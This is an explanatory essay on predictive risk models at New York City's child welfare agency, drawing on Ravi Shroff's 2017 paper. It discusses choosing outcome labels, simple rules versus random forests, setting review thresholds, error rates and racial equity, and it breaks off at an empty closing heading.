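# Ravi Shroff on predictive analytics for city agencies and child welfare

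## Shroff's work with New York's child welfare agency

Ravi Shroff, a statistician at New York University, helped New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) build models that predict which children its investigators will meet again. ACS investigates reports of child abuse and neglect in the city and funds services for families. In 2017 Shroff published a short paper about the work, *Predictive Analytics for City Agencies: Lessons from Children's Services*, in the journal *Big Data*. His main claim is that a data scientist inside a city agency makes many technical decisions that together affect people's lives, and that the officials in charge may be unable to check them.

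Many of these decisions look too small to bring to a commissioner. In a later example, the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a statistical tool to help decide which calls about children to investigate. The tool's developers used a numerical cut-off to choose which recorded facts about a family to keep as inputs. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the tool, that "rather arbitrary" number could have determined whether a family's behavioral health diagnoses or past eligibility for public benefits affected its chance of an investigation. No county official would have recognized the number as a policy on mental illness or poverty. The auditors conclude that such design choices function as policy decisions, which is close to what Shroff had written about New York.

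Shroff trained in mathematics before moving into urban data. According to his university profile, NYU Steinhardt's *Ravi Shroff*, he has a doctorate in mathematics from UC San Diego and a master's degree in applied urban science from NYU's Center for Urban Science and Progress, where he then worked as a senior research scientist. He is now a professor of applied statistics. In 2016–17 he was also a fellow at Data & Society, a New York research institute, where he studied how city governments can design and use simple computational models. ACS is among his past funders, so he wrote the 2017 paper as a participant.

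His later research has mostly concerned courts and police. One 2020 paper, summarized in NYU Steinhardt's *The Judicial System and Policing*, describes a way to build simple statistical rules for expert decisions, such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial. Across 22 domains, the simple rules rivaled complex models that used much more information. If that held in child welfare too, an agency could choose a model its officials can read without losing much accuracy, which would solve part of the problem Shroff described in 2017.

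### The path of a case

A case starts with a report to the State Central Register, New York State's hotline for allegations of child maltreatment. The law requires ACS to investigate the reports it receives. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes these investigations from the parents' side, based on interviews with thirteen Black parents and more than 1,300 pages of public records. Over about sixty days, caseworkers visit the home repeatedly, examine the children, and ask about money, housing, health and family history. They often ask parents to sign forms that give the agency access to medical records.

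The investigators then decide whether evidence supports the report. If it does, the report is substantiated ("indicated" in New York's own records); if not, it is unfounded. ACS may then close the case or refer the family to preventive services, which provide help and supervision while the children stay at home. In other cases, the children go into foster care. Nonprofit agencies under contract to the city run both the preventive services and the foster care.

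Removal, the outcome people fear, is uncommon. Abdurahman (2021), in *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk*, a critique by a writer who wants the system abolished, reports the agency's figures for 2019. ACS investigated more than 84,000 children that year and placed 4% of them, roughly 3,400, in foster care. More than 45,000 children were in preventive services. Shroff's paper gives a figure of about 55,000 a year, but that counts investigations, and one investigation can cover several children in a household. The 2019 figures support Abdurahman's point that a count of removals misses most of what the agency does to families.

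An unfounded report does not always end the agency's involvement. Two of the mothers in Washington's interviews went on to preventive services after investigators found no maltreatment. One of them recalled that, within days of the investigation's start, ACS had offered her three options: preventive services, preventive services under court supervision, or removal of the child. She chose the first. Thirteen interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but they give reason to doubt that "voluntary" services are harmless for a family that a model has flagged by mistake.

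Washington cites research finding that nearly half of the city's Black children will go through an investigation by age eighteen, and that Black children are six times as likely as white children to do so. Any model that ACS builds from its own files will draw on records that reflect this disparity.

### What a predictive risk model does

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome. Weiner and Chor (2019) explain in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* that these are records an agency already keeps in the course of its work. Both were on a team from Chapin Hall, a research center at the University of Chicago, that worked on the ACS models.

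The builder first picks an outcome, for example a new investigation within some fixed period, and a moment in the case at which the model will run. For each past child $i$, everything on file before that moment becomes a list of numbers $x_i$, the predictors: the child's age, the count of earlier reports, the types of allegation. A second number, $y_i$, is 1 if the outcome followed and 0 if it did not. Fitting the model means finding a function $f$ for which

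$$f(x) \approx P(y = 1 \mid x),$$

the probability of the outcome given what was on file. For a new child, $f(x)$ is the risk score. If the model is well calibrated and a hundred children each have a score of 0.2, about twenty of them will go on to have the outcome. Nothing in the score identifies which twenty.

Regression, one way to find $f$, attaches a weight to each predictor, so an official can at least look down the list of weights and object to one. The repeat reports model in Shroff's paper is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data. A tree uses a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a child has had more than two earlier reports or is under one year old, to sort past children into small groups. Its prediction for a new child is the share of the matching group that had the outcome. A person can follow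 one tree but not several hundred at once, and a random forest has no list of weights to object to, so the people running an agency may be unable to check how the model reaches its predictions.

A flexible model with many predictors can fit the quirks of particular cases, so that it looks accurate on the records used to build it but does badly on new ones. To check for this, the builder splits the past cases into training data, used to fit the model, and test data, used only to measure its errors. Weiner and Chor want the two sets to be as similar as possible, so that the test gives an unbiased evaluation. Because of that similarity, the test shows only how the model would have done on more cases like the old ones. It will not pick up the effect of any later changes in reporting habits or casework rules.

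An agency usually sets a threshold and flags cases that score above it for action. A false positive is a flagged case where the outcome did not follow, and a false negative is an unflagged case where it did. Weiner and Chor warn that prediction is not causation. A long record of earlier reports can predict another report without causing any harm to the child, so a high score alone is little help in deciding what a family needs.

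### How the agency came to modeling

Weiner and Chor date the start of ACS's predictive analytics work to 2015–16, when a working group on "frequently encountered families" decided which outcomes the agency would try to predict. One of its categories was families with two or more reports in the previous six months, or four or more in the previous two years. The group was also concerned with families who had spent years in preventive services without reaching their goals, and with children who left foster care and later returned to it.

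Gladys Carrión, the commissioner at the time, had serious doubts about predictive analytics. At a White House event on foster care in 2016, DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist, asked her about using it in her agency. "It scares the hell out of me," she said. According to Abdurahman, Carrión was thinking of civil liberties. She ran a system that in her words served only Black and brown families, and she worried about "widening the net" in the name of helping them. Abdurahman places the exchange in July, but the news report behind the account is from 31 May. Washington cites a letter of 13 May 2016 about building the capacity for predictive modeling in child welfare, so the agency's own preparations were under way by either date.

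Later that year Zymere Perkins, a six-year-old boy in Harlem, was killed by his mother's boyfriend. ACS had investigated the family several times. Reason's *Can Big Data Help Save Abused Kids?* describes a child with bruises, broken bones and no front teeth, whose case city social workers closed simply because his mother said he had fallen. An audit by the city comptroller found that ten children known to ACS had died in three months that summer. Carrión resigned after the Perkins case.

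In February 2017 Mayor Bill de Blasio replaced her with David Hansell of the consulting firm KPMG. Hansell already knew the agency's data, having led a KPMG team that had worked with ACS since 2012 to consolidate its administrative records. He promised a top-to-bottom review of the agency's protective and preventive work and set up a formal quality assurance department.

The working group was defining outcomes before Perkins died, so the work does not appear to have begun as a response to the deaths, although Washington presents the deaths first and then the models. The deaths may well have made the agency's leadership keener. According to Weiner and Chor's timeline, ACS took stock of its data and built its first models in 2016–17. In 2017–18 it trained its own staff to refine them, created bodies for ethical oversight and identified uses for the models. From 2018 it designed those uses,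 put them into practice and tested the models for equity. Washington dates the first use slightly earlier, to 2017, when a model was used to assess families in preventive services. The severe harm model, which ranks open investigations by the predicted chance of severe harm to a child, followed in 2018.

In the same presentation, Weiner and Chor advise agencies to start with a service that needs a better way of choosing whom it reaches, and only then to pick an outcome and build a model. Oddly, by their own timeline, ACS had initial models before it had identified what to use them for. A timeline on a single slide may oversimplify the history, and the people in the working group presumably had some uses in mind. But if the order is roughly right, the builders were choosing outcomes and predictors without a fixed purpose to test them against, so more depended on their own judgment.

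Los Angeles County ended its predictive program in the spring of 2017, after critics challenged it for false positives and for reproducing racial bias, while Allegheny County went ahead, as Data-Smart City Solutions reported. At a panel in New York, ACS deputy commissioner Andrew White contrasted his agency with other large cities, and The Imprint, a child welfare news site, called the ACS approach a "cautious embrace". The difference was partly legal. ACS must investigate every report it receives, so it could not use scores to screen reports out and could use them only once a case was open.

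### The 2017 paper

Shroff's eight-page perspective paper draws on one project, which he worked on with researchers at the City University of New York, including Diane DePanfilis and Maria Rodriguez. It discusses the considerations that go into developing a model and ways for a data scientist to work with an agency's leadership. A paper of this kind can show that a choice came up and what depended on it, but not how often other agencies face the same choice or whether families did better because of the model.

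Shroff points out that the agency's 55,000 investigations a year make a small dataset compared with those of Google or Facebook, which are many orders of magnitude larger. This is a problem when the agency wants to predict a rare outcome. If one investigation in twenty ends in that outcome, a year's records contain fewer than 3,000 examples of it. With so few examples, a model's predictions can depend a good deal on how the builder defines the outcome and which years of records the builder includes.

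Shroff also warns against applying a model to people unlike those in its training data. ACS leaders had decided to use the repeat reports model only for children already in their system, never for the city's children in general. Officials could understand and impose this technical restriction themselves, which suggests that his main claim holds much more for some modeling decisions than for others. If an agency collects data in a systematically biased way, he writes, the only option may be to improve the collection.

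Shroff expected an external ethics advisory board to help ACS weigh the short- and long-term benefits and drawbacks of the "myriad decisions" involved in using machine learning. In *Stats and the City*, a talk at Data & Society on 14 June 2017, Shroff (2017) said that predictive tools should aid the judgment of a judge or caseworker, not replace it. He added that an agency has to understand how its staff actually respond to a recommendation before it can know whether the tool works as intended.

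## Choosing what to predict and which records to use

ACS wants to know which children will be mistreated, but no database records that. Its files contain hotline calls, investigations, findings and foster care placements, so anyone who builds a model from them has to use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) quotes an internal audit of the severe harm model, in which ACS acknowledged that "poor or biased proxies" can misdirect resources, harm families and perpetuate bias.

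### Maltreatment and the records of it

The label, $y_i$, is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Four candidates are easy to confuse: maltreatment, which happens to a child; a report, which is a call somebody makes about it; an investigation, which the agency carries out next; and a substantiated report, which is a conclusion investigators reach.

In an invented example, ACS investigates a mother and her four-year-old son in January and closes the case. In March the mother's boyfriend hits the boy, and nobody outside the home finds out. In May a neighbor who is feuding with the mother calls the hotline and falsely claims that she leaves the boy alone at night. ACS investigates and finds no evidence. In July an analyst adds the boy to the training data and has to choose a value for $y$.

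| Label | Value for the boy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New maltreatment | 1 | The boyfriend hit him in March |
| New report | 1 | The neighbor called in May |
| New investigation | 1 in New York, perhaps 0 in Allegheny County | ACS must investigate a report, while Allegheny's staff may decline to |
| New substantiated report | 0 | Investigators found no evidence for the neighbor's claim |

The analyst cannot see the first row. The report and the investigation match it only by coincidence, because they resulted from a lie told in May and not from the violence in March. The allegation was correctly labeled unsubstantiated because it was a lie, but using that label as the outcome treats the boy as if nothing had happened to him, even though an adult had hit him.

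Jasmine Mitchell, a film student in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS investigated her in 2021 and again a year later. Both reports were unfounded, and she blames an ex-boyfriend for the first and a disgruntled business partner for the second. If the model predicts any new investigation within two years, her daughter is recorded as having had the outcome. She is not if the outcome must be a substantiated report or must occur within six months. Most calls to ACS are unfounded, so cases like hers have a considerable effect on a model that predicts new investigations.

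Substantiation is also an incomplete record of harm. According to ACS's *Report on the Child Welfare Case of Zymere Perkins* (2016), the agency investigated five reports involving the boy before his death. It substantiated three, all for inadequate guardianship, a form of neglect, and judged the other two unfounded, including one in 2016, the year he died. His file would have given a model trained on substantiated reports three findings of neglect but none of the violence that killed him.

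A little arithmetic shows how reporting habits get into a score. Let $M = 1$ if maltreatment occurs and $R = 1$ if somebody makes a report. Then

$$P(R=1) = P(M=1)\,P(R=1 \mid M=1) + P(M=0)\,P(R=1 \mid M=0).$$

Suppose that adults mistreat 10% of the children in each of two neighborhoods. In the first, people report 30% of the mistreated children and 5% of the others, so the overall report rate is 3% + 4.5%, or 7.5%. In the second, where teachers, police and shelter staff see more of family life, people report 60% and 15%, so the rate is 19.5%. A model that predicted reports perfectly would give children in the second neighborhood scores 2.6 times as high on average, though they are no more likely to be mistreated.

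Switching to substantiated reports helps less than one might hope. If investigators substantiate 60% of the reports about mistreated children and 10% of the rest, the rates become 2.25% and 4.95%, so the second neighborhood's rate is still 2.2 times as high. Investigators can throw out false reports, but they cannot add the mistreated children whom nobody reported, and the first neighborhood has more of those children. All these figures are made up, but any city where some families are watched more closely than others will have some version of this problem.

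Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, instead trained its screening tool on whether a child was later removed from home, involved in an investigation, or both. Removal is a serious event, but it is also the agency's own decision, so a model that predicts it partly predicts how caseworkers and judges behave.

According to Weiner and Chor, the severe harm model predicts whether a child will have at least one substantiated allegation of severe harm within two years of the start of the investigation. This outcome is closer to what people fear than a new report is, but it is also much rarer. It applied to 5.7% of roughly 200,000 children, which leaves about 11,000 positive examples to learn from.

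### The repeat reports model

The label in Shroff's repeat reports model is a new investigation of a child already known to ACS. ACS conducts these investigations itself, so its records of them should be nearly complete. They are also common enough to give the model plenty of examples of the outcome. A narrower label would have given it fewer, and Shroff already considered the dataset small.

What the model was for is less clear-cut. Among the intended uses of predictions about repeat reports, Weiner and Chor list quality assurance reviews, a program of clinical consultation for caseworkers and a dashboard for staff. They also advise choosing an outcome that matches the risks a service is supposed to reduce. By that test a new investigation is a loose fit. An agency handing out a limited service would ideally want to know, for each child,

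$$P(y=1 \mid x, \text{no service}) - P(y=1 \mid x, \text{service}),$$

the amount by which the service lowers the chance of a bad outcome. An ordinary risk score estimates the chance of the outcome under whatever the agency happened to do in the past. A family may have a high score and gain nothing from parenting classes, because its trouble is a hostile neighbor or an unaffordable apartment. Preventive services also bring more professionals into the home, and some of them must by law report suspected maltreatment. A service could therefore raise the number of new reports even while it helped the child.

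A model's name can obscure what it predicts. According to Washington, ACS first called its 2017 model for families in preventive services the "service termination conference" model and later renamed it the "repeat maltreatment model". ACS's records cannot directly show repeat maltreatment. It is unclear whether this model grew out of the one in Shroff's paper.

ACS's promise to score only children already in its system guards against the mismatch of populations that Shroff warned about. Some agencies have gone further, for understandable reasons. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes Hello Baby, a program in Allegheny County. Maltreatment is uncommon in any one year, even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits. A program that relies on simple criteria therefore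 has to serve many families before anyone can detect an effect, and a risk model can help it concentrate on the families at highest risk.

New York's promise has no legal force. Abdurahman points out that if ACS broke it, no law would require the agency to tell families or entitle them to a remedy.

Even if a model is limited to children the agency already knows, that population can change over time within the same agency. ACS trained the severe harm model on cases from 2013 and 2014 and put it into use in 2018. Between those dates, Zymere Perkins died and, according to the child welfare critic Richard Wexler, whom Abdurahman cites, removals surged as the agency reacted. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that the agency mixes current and past data to avoid depending on historical patterns. This is sensible, although newer records reflect the habits of newer caseworkers.

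### Families new to the system

Among the children ACS may score, those in a family's first investigation are more like the general population than the others are. Their families have no history with the agency, and much of the data these models use comes from that history. *Predictive Risk Modeling for First Time Investigations* (Shroff, DePanfilis and colleagues, 2019) studies this group. The conference abstract covers more than 450,000 investigations and almost 470,000 children over six years at "a large urban child welfare agency". It does not name the agency, but two of its four authors, Teresa De Candia and Allon Yaroni, worked at ACS. The total averages about 75,000 investigations a year, compared with 55,000 in Shroff's earlier paper, so if the agency is ACS, the two works probably count investigations differently.

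An investigation counted as first-time if no child in the household had any earlier contact with child protective services and no alleged perpetrator had any recent contact. The researchers then trained a random forest to predict a substantiated re-investigation within six months, a stricter label than the one in the repeat reports model. They also compared results across several alternatives.

First-time investigations tended to be less severe and to involve fewer and younger children. Children in repeat investigations were more than twice as likely to have a bad outcome, whichever outcome the researchers chose. Prediction was also "substantially more difficult" for first-time families. One would expect this if the predictions depend heavily on the number of earlier reports, which is always zero for these families.

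A false negative here is a child whom the model rates low-risk, and whom an agency might therefore leave alone, but who then has a substantiated re-report. In their abstract, Shroff and colleagues report that the model would produce fewer than a third as many false negatives as chance alone. Suppose, for example, that 4% of first-time children have a substantiated re-report within six months and that an agency wants to classify 2,000 of them as low-risk. About 80 of those 2,000 would have a substantiated re-report if the agency picked them at random, compared with fewer than 27 if it used the model.

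That is a useful result for a group the agency knows so little about, and it suggests the agency could bother fewer families. But no agency picks families at random. Caseworkers have visited the home and met the children, and they already sort cases using their own judgment and standard forms. A random forest could do much better than chance and still do worse than caseworkers, or no better than a rule that uses only the child's age and the type of allegation. The internal audit of the severe harm model made a more demanding comparison. The Markup reports that the model predicted which past cases ended in harm more accurately than criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old.

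The one-third figure also depends on the label. If an adult hurts one of the 2,000 children set aside and nobody calls the hotline, that child counts as a success for the model. The figure also does not cover families at the other end of the ranking, who may mistakenly receive services they do not need.

### Simple rules or a random forest

After choosing a label and a set of records, the builder has to decide how complicated the model should be. The simple rules Shroff helped develop are an alternative to a random forest. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a three-step method for making such a rule, a checklist that a judge or caseworker can add up mentally.

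The first step is to select at most $k$ predictors. The builder adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. The second is to regress: the builder fits a logistic regression using only those predictors, which gives each a weight $\beta_j$. The third is to round. For a chosen maximum $M$, often 3, each weight becomes

$$w_j = \text{round}\left(\frac{M\beta_j}{\max_i |\beta_i|}\right).$$

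Suppose a child welfare model has three predictors, with invented weights of 1.2 for two or more earlier reports, 0.7 for a child under one year old, and 0.3 for an allegation of physical abuse. Dividing each weight by 1.2 and multiplying by 3 gives 3, 1.75 and 0.75, which round to 3, 2 and 1. A baby with two earlier reports and no allegation of physical abuse scores 5 out of 6. A commissioner can read the whole model in a few seconds and dispute any part of it.

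The loss in accuracy was modest in Jung and colleagues' tests. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Across 21 public datasets, rules with at most five predictors averaged 87%, compared with 92% for random forests that could use all the predictors. The researchers also studied pretrial release, using 165,000 cases from a large urban prosecutor's office. A rule based only on the defendant's age and number of missed court dates did almost as well as a random forest with 64 predictors. They estimated that judges who followed the rule could release 79% of defendants instead of 69% without any rise in missed court dates.

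Why so little is lost has a partial mathematical explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, treat the dropped predictors and rounded weights as random noise added to the scores of a full model. If the full scores follow a normal distribution with the same variance in both groups, those with the outcome and those without, then

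$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\gamma$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a group. The square root softens the damage. With as much noise as there is variation in the scores ($\gamma = 1$), an AUC of 90% falls to about 82%. Whether eight points is a small price depends on what the agency does with the ranking.

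The pretrial study also shows that a readable model can make a questionable predictor easy to spot. When Jung and colleagues let the method choose among all the predictors, it produced a five-predictor rule in which unstable housing added three points to a defendant's risk score, as much as three or more missed court dates did. They warned that this could be statistically true and still bad for poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed court dates. A builder can drop housing from a random forest too, but somebody first has to suspect that it matters. Relying on that suspicion is risky when a predictor may stand in for race, as a family's neighborhood can.

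It is unclear how far these 2020 results carry over to child welfare. The 21 public datasets cover subjects such as credit approval, tumors, mushrooms and wine, where the decision-maker's action does not change the outcome. The target outcome occurred in at least 10% of cases in every dataset, whereas ACS's severe harm label applied to 5.7% of children. A model that can pick up unusual combinations of facts may have an advantage when the outcome is rare. Fitting a checklist and a random forest to the same ACS records would test this. In the study of first-time families, a five-line checklist would have been a far better baseline than chance.

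### Abdurahman's objection to the data

All of this assumes that it is reasonable to learn from ACS's records, which Abdurahman denies. In her view, Shroff's advice to improve biased data collection "perniciously circumvents" the inequality that produced the records and makes it easier to ask for more of them.

The example of the two neighborhoods above supports her first point. Every call was on file with the correct date and code, yet the scores were still 2.6 times as high in one neighborhood as in the other, so better record-keeping would not have changed the result. Shroff could reply that changing who reports whom, and for what, also counts as improving data collection. But a statistician on contract has no control over that, and ACS has little.

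Abdurahman also points out how long the records last. New York's hotline register keeps a substantiated report until ten years after the youngest child named in it turns 18, so a report about a newborn stays on file until that child is 28 and may well be a parent. ACS's working group on frequently encountered families listed as an outcome of interest children who spend time in foster care and later appear in a case as the parent. A model with access to these records can rate a parent as higher risk because they were in care as a child.

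The families in the training data never agreed to this use of their records, and Abdurahman notes that they have no recourse if they object. Agencies do study their own files without asking everyone in them, and requiring permission might leave ACS unable to examine its own mistakes. But many of these families gave their information to investigators they were afraid to refuse, rather than in exchange for a service they wanted, and the resulting model scores families much like them.

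The best defense of the project is its stated purpose. New York State chose the investigations firm Kroll in February 2017 as the outside monitor of the agency's protective and preventive work, according to an ACS press release that December. In its 2017 report, which Abdurahman quotes at length, Kroll described models that each used about 170 data points. It wrote that their goal was "to provide enhanced services to high-need families", not to find children to remove. Kroll thought this spared ACS the hard questions about false positives that other agencies faced. If the worst result of a mistaken flag is an offer of help, a noisy label and a skewed set of records seem much less serious.

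Abdurahman replies that the services are themselves a form of surveillance. A family in preventive services has workers in its home and new entries in its file, and those entries can become data for the next model. She observes that Kroll claimed only that ACS's predictions had a different purpose, not that they were more accurate than anyone else's. Kroll also recommended that ACS seek data from the housing authority and the police to build more models. Abdurahman asks why an agency that wants police records on families would not also want records of what the police do to children, or why it would collect data on how families in homeless shelters behave but not on the condition of the shelters.

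Her description of services as surveillance doesn't fit families who asked for help and were glad to get it. But it does refute Kroll's suggestion that false positives hardly matter when the outcome is a service, since an unwanted service burdens the family. Kroll's account of the purpose also soon became outdated. In 2018 ACS began using the severe harm model to choose open investigations for review by senior staff. The Markup reports that these staff can direct caseworkers to conduct more interviews or consult the agency's family court lawyers.

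## Setting the cut-off and comparing errors across racial groups

ACS has enough staff to give a second look to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's annual list of the predictive tools its agencies use. Since May 2018, ACS has used the severe harm model to choose those cases. The model is the agency's own and came after the work in Shroff's paper. Washington writes that consultants from New York University and the City University of New York helped ACS build it, but does not name them.

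Picking 3,000 cases means setting a cut-off on a ranked list. Wherever it is set, some children who will be harmed fall below it and some who won't be harmed rank above it.

### Versions of the model

The early version, which Weiner and Chor described in slides from May 2019, scored each child on day 7 of an investigation. It used about 200 predictors, including counts of past investigations, 23 types of allegation, 19 safety factors, the ages of the mother and child, and the family's community district. It predicted substantiated severe harm within two years, an outcome recorded for 5.7% of the children.

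Later documents give a slightly different description. The internal audit obtained by The Markup reports 279 variables, including the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes. According to the city's current lists, scoring happens on day 10, and severe harm means a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse. An investigation also takes the score of its highest-scoring child, according to the same lists, so a family with four children has four chances to rank high.

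The sources give different dates for the training data. Weiner and Chor, like The Markup, say the cases are from 2013 and 2014. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024) lists investigations that closed between April 2014 and April 2016, with another year of cases for testing. The office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) repeats those dates. Washington gives 2009 to 2017 for two ACS models together.

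The 2013–14 dates fit the launch best. The agency labels a case by what happens to the child over the next two years, so in May 2018 it could not yet have labeled an investigation that closed in April 2017. The later dates may therefore belong to a later version, though the city's lists don't mention one. The choice of years matters because removals surged after Zymere Perkins's death in 2016. A test on cases from 2016–17, unlike one on cases from 2013–14, would show how well the model performed during that surge.

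In 2025 ACS retrained the model on a much larger set of about 815,000 observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022, citing changes in policy and practice as a reason. The newer data should be less out of date, but the retraining creates two new problems. ACS now tests the model on cases from the same years as the training data, which is an easier test than predicting later cases. The new data also include more than four years in which ACS was already using the model to choose cases for review. If a review prevented an injury, the child appears in the records as unharmed, so the retrained model will tend to rate similar children as safer than they would be without a review.

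### How often a flag is wrong

Three measures describe a model's errors at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of children *without* the outcome whom it flags. Precision, the measure that matters most to a flagged family, is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome.

Weiner and Chor give an example threshold with a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.12. Applied to 200,000 children, those rates give roughly these counts:

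| | Severe harm on record | No severe harm on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,700 | 22,600 | 28,300 |
| Not flagged | 5,700 | 166,000 | 171,700 |
| Total | 11,400 | 188,600 | 200,000 |

The model flags about 14% of the children, which matches the "top 15%" on the slides, allowing for rounding. Of the 28,300 children flagged, 5,700 were harmed, so precision is about 20%. The model also misses half of the harmed children.

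A false positive rate of 12% sounds low, but it applies to a group more than sixteen times as large as the group of harmed children. If $p$ is the share of children with the outcome, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same two rates and an outcome that affected 30% of children, precision would be 64%. At 5.7%, even a model that caught every harmed child would be wrong about two flags in three if its false positive rate stayed at 12%. To be right more often than wrong while catching half the harmed children, it would need a false positive rate of about 3%.

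In an internal audit quoted by The Markup, ACS acknowledges that the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct" because severe harm is so rare. But children flagged at the example threshold are still about three and a half times as likely to have the outcome as children picked at random, whose rate is 5.7%, so the frequent errors don't prove that the model is bad. Whether it is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. A flag would be a poor basis for removing a child from home, but a fairly good one for deciding which case files a senior colleague should read.

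### Two ways to set a threshold

Officials can start from the errors they are willing to tolerate. They might insist on catching 80% of harmed children, or on flagging no more than 5% of the others. Weiner and Chor note that officials can fix one of these rates but not both. Each threshold gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and the model determines which pairs are possible (its ROC curve). Once officials choose the true positive rate, they have to accept the corresponding false positive rate or get a better model.

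The alternative is to set the cut-off by how many cases staff can review, as ACS does. It ranks the open investigations and works down the list until its reviewers have no more time. About 6% of investigations get a review.

The 20% precision in the example above is for the top 15% of children in an older version of the model, whereas the reviews cover the top 6% of investigations. Precision usually rises with the threshold, so a larger share of the reviewed cases probably involve children who will be harmed. But if the admission in the audit applies to these cases, as it seems to, that share is still below half. More than 1,500 of the 3,000 reviews each year would then concern families in which investigators substantiate no later severe harm.

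Setting the threshold by how many cases reviewers can handle is practical, and it spares officials from choosing how many wrong flags to accept for each correct one. At the example threshold, the agency would flag four children wrongly for each one it flagged correctly. The ratio is worse among children just above the threshold, because they are at lower risk than the average flagged child. A commissioner who set the threshold by tolerated error would have to defend such a ratio in public.

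The cut-off also changes with the number of investigations, which is unrelated to any particular child. In 2021, according to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, ACS had the same 3,000 reviews for about 56,000 investigations. With 50,000 investigations and a similar spread of scores, a family could make the list with a slightly lower score. Two families with identical files could be treated differently because one was investigated in a busier year.

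Shroff's officials should be able to check the choice of cut-off, a technical decision. If someone shows them a table of four counts, they can form an opinion on it without understanding a random forest.

### Two goals for equity, and a third inside them

Weiner and Chor list two goals for what they call model equity. Parity means that the impact is the same for all groups, and prediction quality means that the error rates are the same for all groups. A useful model cannot meet both goals when the groups have different rates of recorded harm.

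In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 children each, with recorded severe harm to 100 children in group A and 50 in group B. The model has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it satisfies prediction quality exactly. It flags 140 children in group A (50 harmed and 90 others) and 120 in group B (25 harmed and 95 others), so the impact is unequal even though the error rates are equal. To flag 130 in each group, ACS would need a higher threshold for A and a lower one for B, and the error rates would no longer match.

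The conflict here is real but rather small. The gap in the share of children flagged is

$$(p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02,$$

or two percentage points. When an outcome is rare, most flags are false positives, and a model with equal false positive rates hands those out almost evenly.

A much larger conflict comes from the slides' explanation of prediction quality, which is that in practice "equally risky cases are treated the same". This differs from requiring equal error rates. It calls for a single threshold for everyone, applied to scores that mean the same thing in each group.

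Suppose the model gives only two scores, 24% and 4%, each accurate for both groups. In group A, 300 children have the high score, and in group B, 50 do. The agency flags every child with the high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged children with recorded harm | 72 (24%) | 12 (24%) |
| Unharmed children flagged | 228 of 900 (25%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |
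| Harmed children missed | 28 of 100 | 38 of 50 |

In this example, the agency treats equally risky children alike, and a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Yet the agency flags six times as many children in group A. It is six times as likely to flag an unharmed child in group A as one in group B, and it will probably miss a harmed child in group B. The example is extreme to make the effect clear, but an agency that uses one threshold for everyone will tend to have some difference in error rates wherever recorded risk differs between groups.

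ACS seems to have chosen prediction quality. A spokesperson told The Markup that its audits examine whether the model performs similarly across racial and ethnic groups, and whether it makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. She did not mention parity. A Defector essay hostile to the agency quotes the internal audit as finding "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". ACS attributes this partly to genuine differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". Without the figures, an outsider can't tell which of the goals the model misses, or by how much.

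### Race and its proxies

The early model used the child's race as a predictor, which Weiner and Chor list in six categories, including "unknown". ACS later removed race from the model. By 2023, according to VICE, the agency was telling the state comptroller's auditors that it had reduced disparities by "eliminating certain types of racial and ethnic data". According to the internal audit, the model no longer uses race explicitly but does use "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)". These are the family's borough, zoning area and community district.

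New York's neighborhoods are segregated enough that including a family's district matters. If most of the Black families under investigation live in a few districts, a model without the race column can recover much of the same information from the district column. Other predictors track poverty. Defector lists the state of the family's home, its "financial resource management", and whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to provide food, clothing, shelter or medical care. The last item doesn't distinguish parents who can't afford a doctor from those who refuse to call one.

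There is also an argument for leaving race in the model. If people call the hotline about Black families on weaker grounds than they do about white families, three earlier reports are weaker evidence about a Black family. A model that includes race could learn to give those reports less weight, while a model without it would weigh them the same for both groups. But this correction works only if the outcome label is sound. If the label is biased in the same way as the reports, a model that includes race will learn that bias too. A public agency would also have a hard time defending a score that depends openly on a child's race, whether the adjustment raised or lowered it.

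Dropping geography would be easier to defend, and ACS could test the effect by fitting the model with and without the three location variables, then comparing accuracy and the share of each racial group above the cut-off for review. If accuracy barely changed, there would be little reason to keep the variables.

### Did the model beat the caseworkers?

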